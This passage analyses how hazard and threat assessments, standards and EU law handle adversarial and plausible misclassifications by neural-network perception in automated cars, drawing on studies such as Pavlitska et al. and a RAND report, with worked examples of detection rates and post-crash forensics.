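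In the lane-centring study, analysts rated five hazards for Level 2 cars twice, once for an engaged driver and once for a driver who was not engaged. Four of the hazards rose from ASIL B to ASIL D when the driver was not engaged. The fifth, in which the system actively steers the car out of its lane, was ASIL D in both cases.

The analysts had reason to consider both kinds of driver. Several reports had described people misusing Level 2 systems. One experiment found that a distracted driver took about 0.7 seconds to start steering after a warning sound or vibration, and other research suggested that attention could take around 10 seconds to return to the road. The analysts also found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on rating controllability for automated vehicles. For Levels 4 and 5, where some designs have no steering wheel or pedals, they always rated controllability as C3.

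NHTSA's two ratings distinguish attentive drivers from inattentive ones. A plausible misclassification can leave an attentive driver little better off than a distracted one, because no warning sounds and nothing on the display looks wrong. The study didn't cover this case because it was limited to electronic malfunctions and left mistaken perception to separate analysis. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) examines a Level 3 motorway system for hazards that arise without a malfunction. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), the industry's guidance on choosing an ASIL, concentrates on systems that control the vehicle's motion.

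### TARA and the undetected attack

In a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), engineers first identify the assets worth protecting and the properties, such as integrity, that an attacker might compromise. They describe each threat as a scenario with an attacker, a method, a weakness and an outcome. They then rate the scenario's impact and the attack's feasibility, combine these ratings into a risk level, and decide whether to reduce or accept the risk.

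Pavlitska and colleagues describe a scenario in which the asset is the output of a car's perception software. An attacker puts a sticker on a vehicle, and the software detects an empty road where the vehicle is. The researchers rate the impact as high because the car could crash, and the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. The resulting risk is high, and they propose to reduce it through adversarial training and other measures to make the software robust.

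Their TARA has no rating that corresponds to controllability, but it still relies on someone or something noticing the attack. They give a low feasibility rating to inserting an object that makes no sense in the scene, because the attack is "detectable if monitored". They also accept the risk of delayed outputs, provided somebody monitors it. Monitoring offers less protection against a false label that suits the scene, since such a label often passes consistency checks.

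### Five weaknesses and two procedures

Pavlitska and colleagues combine HARA and TARA in a single workflow and apply it to five weaknesses of neural networks in camera-based perception, for cars at Levels 3 and 4. Besides the four weaknesses in the table, they assess attacks that exploit poor generalisation, meaning failure in unfamiliar scenes, and rate the risk as high.

| Weakness | Hazard | Controllability | Risk from attack |
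|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Slow output delays braking or steering | C3: driver cannot override in time | Low to medium |
| Explainability | Failures stay hidden from developers | C3: driver unaware of the malfunction | Medium |
| Plausibility | False obstacles cause wrong manoeuvres | C2: driver can possibly regain control | Medium |
| Robustness | Crafted input causes a misclassification | C3: no driver to fall back on at Level 4 and above | High |

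The plausibility and robustness ratings in the table are based on different assumptions: the C2 rating for absurd outputs is for a car whose driver can take over, while the C3 rating for crafted misclassifications is for a car with no driver. The difference between the ratings therefore doesn't show that drivers notice absurd outputs more easily. In a Level 4 car, a false obstacle would be just as uncontrollable as a misread sign. In a Level 3 car, where a driver may be available, a C3 rating for the misread sign would need another justification, possibly that the driver can't see that anything is wrong.

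A plausible misclassification can fall under more than one of these categories. If an attacker causes it, it belongs under robustness, but the driver is also unaware of it, which is the reason for the C3 rating under explainability. Two careful assessors could therefore use the table to justify different risk ratings for the same attack. The sticker that hides a vehicle has a high risk under robustness, while a stealthy misclassification that nobody can trace has a medium risk under explainability.

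The paper acknowledges that its ratings are the authors' judgement and aren't based on incident data or on agreement among several experts. The ratings are useful for finding gaps in an assessment, but they aren't evidence that one type of error is more dangerous than another.

### When attacks outweigh random errors

Assessors using HARA assume that the malfunction has occurred, and those using TARA give attacks a rough feasibility rating, so neither procedure estimates how often attacks happen. To compare attacks with random errors, an assessor would need figures like the invented ones below. An "encounter" is one car passing one altered sign.

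| | Random errors | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before any detection | 1 in 10,000 hours, or 100 per million hours | 50% of encounters, or 0.5 per encounter |
| Automated checks catch | 95%, leaving 5 | 30%, leaving 0.35 |
| People then catch | 60%, leaving 2 per million hours | 10%, leaving 0.315 per encounter |

If λ is the number of encounters per million hours, the two risks are equal when

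0.315 × λ = 2

which gives λ ≈ 6.3. Below that rate, random errors cause more uncaught failures, and above it attacks do.

A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 400 hours a year covers 4 million hours, so the two risks would be equal at about 25 encounters a year. There will be no encounters unless someone alters a sign, but if 50 of those cars pass a particular junction every day, one person who alters the stop sign there could cause 25 encounters in less than a day.

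Engineers can estimate the rate of a hardware fault by running many parts and counting failures. Even a test with no failures is informative. If faults occur independently at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T hours is exp(−rT). Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit of about

r = 3 / T

Ten million hours without a fault would suggest a rate below 0.3 per million hours. An assessor who applied the same formula to attacks would conclude that they were far too rare to matter, since 0.3 is much less than 6.3.

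That conclusion would be unsafe because the attack rate can change. Someone might publish a method that works on a popular car, and many people might copy it the next week. Unlike hardware faults such as a worn connector, attackers can also study new defences and change their approach. A record of no attacks may also be incomplete. Suppose the fleet met 20 altered signs and misread 10. At the rates in the table, checks and people would catch between three and four of the misreadings and might not recognise any of them as attacks.

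Assessors can't predict how many encounters there will be, so the calculation is more useful in reverse. They can judge whether 25 a year is plausible for a given fleet and place. If it is, the fact that few random errors remain after detection does not justify ignoring attacks.

### When both layers of detection miss the same error

The table multiplies the two detection rates, which assumes that checks and people fail independently. They may tend to miss the same errors, because both rely partly on whether a label fits its surroundings. People may also look less carefully when a check has raised no alarm.

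The assumption matters more for random errors than for attacks. Suppose that 90 of the 100 random errors are absurd and 10 are plausible. Checks catch every absurd error and half of the plausible ones, or 95 per cent overall. People who saw all 100 errors would catch 65 per cent of the absurd ones and 15 per cent of the plausible ones, or 60 per cent overall. But the five errors that get past the checks are all plausible, and people catch only 15 per cent of those. That leaves 4.25 errors per million hours instead of 2, although neither average has changed.

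For attacks, whether the two layers are independent hardly changes the result, because both catch so few of them. If people miss every error that the automated checks miss, 0.35 errors per encounter remain, compared with 0.315 if the layers are independent. In this example, adding a person to an automated check therefore does little for safety in either case.

ISO 26262 lets designers meet a high integrity level with two redundant parts built to a lower level, provided that nothing can make both parts fail together. An error that fits the scene may make a consistency check and a supervisor fail together. A second check would be more independent if it used different evidence, such as the outline of a traffic sign.

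### How feasible attacks are

If attacks are very difficult to carry out, systems will rarely encounter them. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues make this case in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report for the US Department of Defense. They imagined one side searching for a valuable vehicle with cameras, radar and intercepted communications, while the other side tried to hide it.

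For the camera test, Zhang and colleagues attached printed adversarial patches to a Jeep, drove it around a remote property, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They designed the patches with full knowledge of the three detection models. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero, but the printed patches worked much less well. At about 100 feet, the printed patches could make a model detect the Jeep as two separate objects, but higher up the camera couldn't resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. The researchers estimate that a patch might have to be the size of a football field to work from the distances at which military aircraft operate.

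They also calculate that, at 30 frames a second, software fooled by a patch in 99 per cent of frames would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, which would be enough to track it. But the calculation assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. If errors come in long runs, as detectors' misses often do, the correct frames could all fall in one short burst.

A test of software that recognises speakers by voice supports the argument that attackers often don't need machine learning. An adversarial change to the recordings cut accuracy from 82 to 70 per cent. Reducing the sampling rate by 10 per cent, which listeners didn't notice, cut it to 32 per cent. However, the adversarial change had been designed to mislead transcription software, so it was not the strongest possible attack on speaker recognition.

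Secrecy offered limited protection in a test on small images. An attacker with complete knowledge of a simple classifier reduced its accuracy from 73 to 8 per cent, and an attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data still reduced it to 18 per cent.

The report's limits matter for cars and hospitals. It covers only attacks that hide objects, not those that relabel or invent them. It also excludes attacks delivered digitally, on the grounds that an attacker inside a military network could do worse things than alter images. In a hospital archive, though, altering an image might be the attacker's goal.

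The argument about distance is also weaker on the road. Zhang and colleagues stress that the people hiding the vehicle can't control where the aircraft flies. An attacker who puts a sticker on a sign doesn't need that control, because the road determines how every car approaches the sign, and the cars come within a few metres of it. Even so, Wang, Xie and colleagues mostly failed to hide signs from production cars.

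Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri take the threat more seriously in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*. They review 237 papers published up to May 2025 and describe physical attacks, such as stickers on traffic signs, as persistent across different models and conditions. They also point out that perception feeds directly into planning and control with little or no human oversight, so an early error can grow. Their evidence comes from research on attacks and defences and doesn't show how often anyone attempts an attack outside a laboratory.

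A TARA that rates these attacks as hard to carry out may soon be out of date. During the RAND project, other researchers developed an attack on speaker recognition that worked over the air in 70 to 100 per cent of laboratory tests. The older audio attack that the project tested had failed once the sound passed through a microphone and a radio. A feasibility rating should therefore have a review date, and the team should also reconsider it whenever someone demonstrates a new method.

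### What the standards require

ISO 21448, the companion standard for systems that perform inadequately without malfunctioning, requires developers to look for the conditions that trigger such errors. Deliberate attacks fall under the security standard. If dirt makes a system read a stop sign as "give way", engineers would therefore handle the error under ISO 21448, but if a sticker had the same effect, it would go to the security team.

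Pavlitska and colleagues note that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. Gauerhof (2024) explains why this is a problem in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*. Engineers normally test a component against a specification, but nobody can write down everything that counts as a pedestrian on every kind of street, so researchers compare models on benchmarks instead. Gauerhof objects that the model with the best benchmark score may be unsafe, and that one with a lower average score may be safe if it meets the requirements that matter.

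ISO/PAS 8800 was still in development when she finished the thesis in 2022. ISO published it in 2024 as guidance on AI in road vehicles. Among the standards they reviewed, Pavlitska and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive on the risks of machine learning. It directly addresses weak robustness and generalisation, and recommends redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data.

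UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires developers to write a safety case, which is a rigorous argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard explicitly covers vulnerability to adversarial attacks. A safety case suits plausible misclassifications because a reviewer can challenge each step of the argument. If a company claims that the driver will correct misread signs, for example, the reviewer can ask how many drivers noticed a false "give way" label in tests. Results for obviously wrong labels such as "horse" would not be enough to support the claim.

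According to the review, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 cover plausibility as well as robustness. However, the review uses "plausibility" in the engineering sense, so a false label that fits the junction would meet that requirement. To catch such a label, an assessor would have to test robustness and human detection together, using the wrong labels people are least likely to question.

### Oversight and robustness in EU law

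The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Article 15 requires robustness and security, including protection against adversarial examples.

Pavlitska and colleagues describe automated driving as a high-risk application to which these duties apply. However, Article 2 exempts vehicles covered by EU type-approval law from most of the EU AI Act, including Articles 14 and 15. The Act affects these vehicles less directly, by requiring the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

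The duties have also not yet started for the systems they do cover. In July 2026, The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Human oversight under Article 14, like controllability in a HARA, relies on a person noticing that something is wrong. A supervisor with a clear display, good training and an override button can still miss a wrong label that looks right. The robustness duty in Article 15 is likely to matter more for these errors because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing them.

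### Telling attacks from ordinary errors afterwards

After a crash, investigators may know that the software misread something but not why, because they often can't infer the cause from the error alone. Gauerhof describes a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot misclassified a lorry with a white tarpaulin that was crossing the road. The lorry was ordinary, but an attacker might try to cause the same error.

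Investigators can learn a lot from detailed logs when a system's output was erratic. The investigators' report on the Uber crash in Tempe shows the pedestrian's changing labels and which sensor dominated at each moment. From this, Zhang and colleagues inferred that the software was relying on individual sensors as detections appeared instead of combining their data properly.

A plausible error may leave no evidence of an attack. If software reads a stop sign as "give way" in every frame with high confidence, the log looks the same as it would at a real give-way sign. A car that saves data only after a crash or hard braking may keep no record of the error. If a driver complains, an engineer might file the case as an ordinary misreading, add the picture to the training data and close the case. The next version of the software would then read that sign correctly, but nobody would look for whoever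 altered it.

Zhang and colleagues expect that once an attack is known, developing a countermeasure will take days to weeks and distributing it as a software update will take hours. They give no fixed time for noticing the attack, because that depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts.

Pavlitska and colleagues make traceability a goal in both their safety and their security analysis, and propose logging as one way to achieve it. To distinguish an attack from an ordinary error, investigators would need more than a list of labels:

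- the original camera images from before, during and after the error, with a digital signature made at the moment of capture, so that they can tell whether someone altered the file later
- the exact version of the model, so that they can run the images through it again
- the scores for every class, and the results of consistency checks even when these raised no alarm
- the time and place, and how other cars read the same object before and after
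- what the display showed and what the driver did
- the object itself, or close photographs taken before anyone cleans or replaces it

Investigators can digitally remove a sticker from a recorded image and check whether the model then labels it correctly. If it does, the sticker caused the error, but somebody may have put it there for an innocent reason. To judge whether the sticker was part of an attack, they would also have to find out how often ordinary stickers cause errors in the same model.

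A misread stop sign with a sticker on it could be strong evidence of an attack for one model and weak evidence for another, depending on how often each model misreads signs with ordinary stickers. As an invented example, suppose that one in 100 stickers on stop signs is part of an attack, and that an attack sticker causes a misreading on half of all passes. If an ordinary sticker causes a misreading once in 1,000 passes, a misreading is 500 times as likely with an attack sticker, so it shifts the odds of an attack from 99 to 1 against to about 5 to 1 in favour. If an ordinary sticker causes a misreading once in 20 passes, a misreading is only 10 times as likely with an attack sticker, and the odds are still about 10 to 1 against an attack.

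Records from many cars can reveal errors that no driver noticed. Suppose a fleet misreads one stop sign in 1,000, and 200 of its cars pass a certain sign each day. They will misread it once every five days on average. If the errors are independent, five or more misreadings in one day would happen by chance about once in 440,000 days. An alert set at that threshold across 10,000 such signs would give a false alarm roughly every six weeks, which a maintenance team could easily handle.

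A map of known signs would help to recognise misreadings of road signs that observers miss, as would comparing each car's label with those that earlier cars gave at the same place. Mud, wear or a new shadow, as well as an attack, can make many cars misread one sign, so an alert from either check would only be a reason to send someone to inspect the sign and photograph it before wiping it clean.
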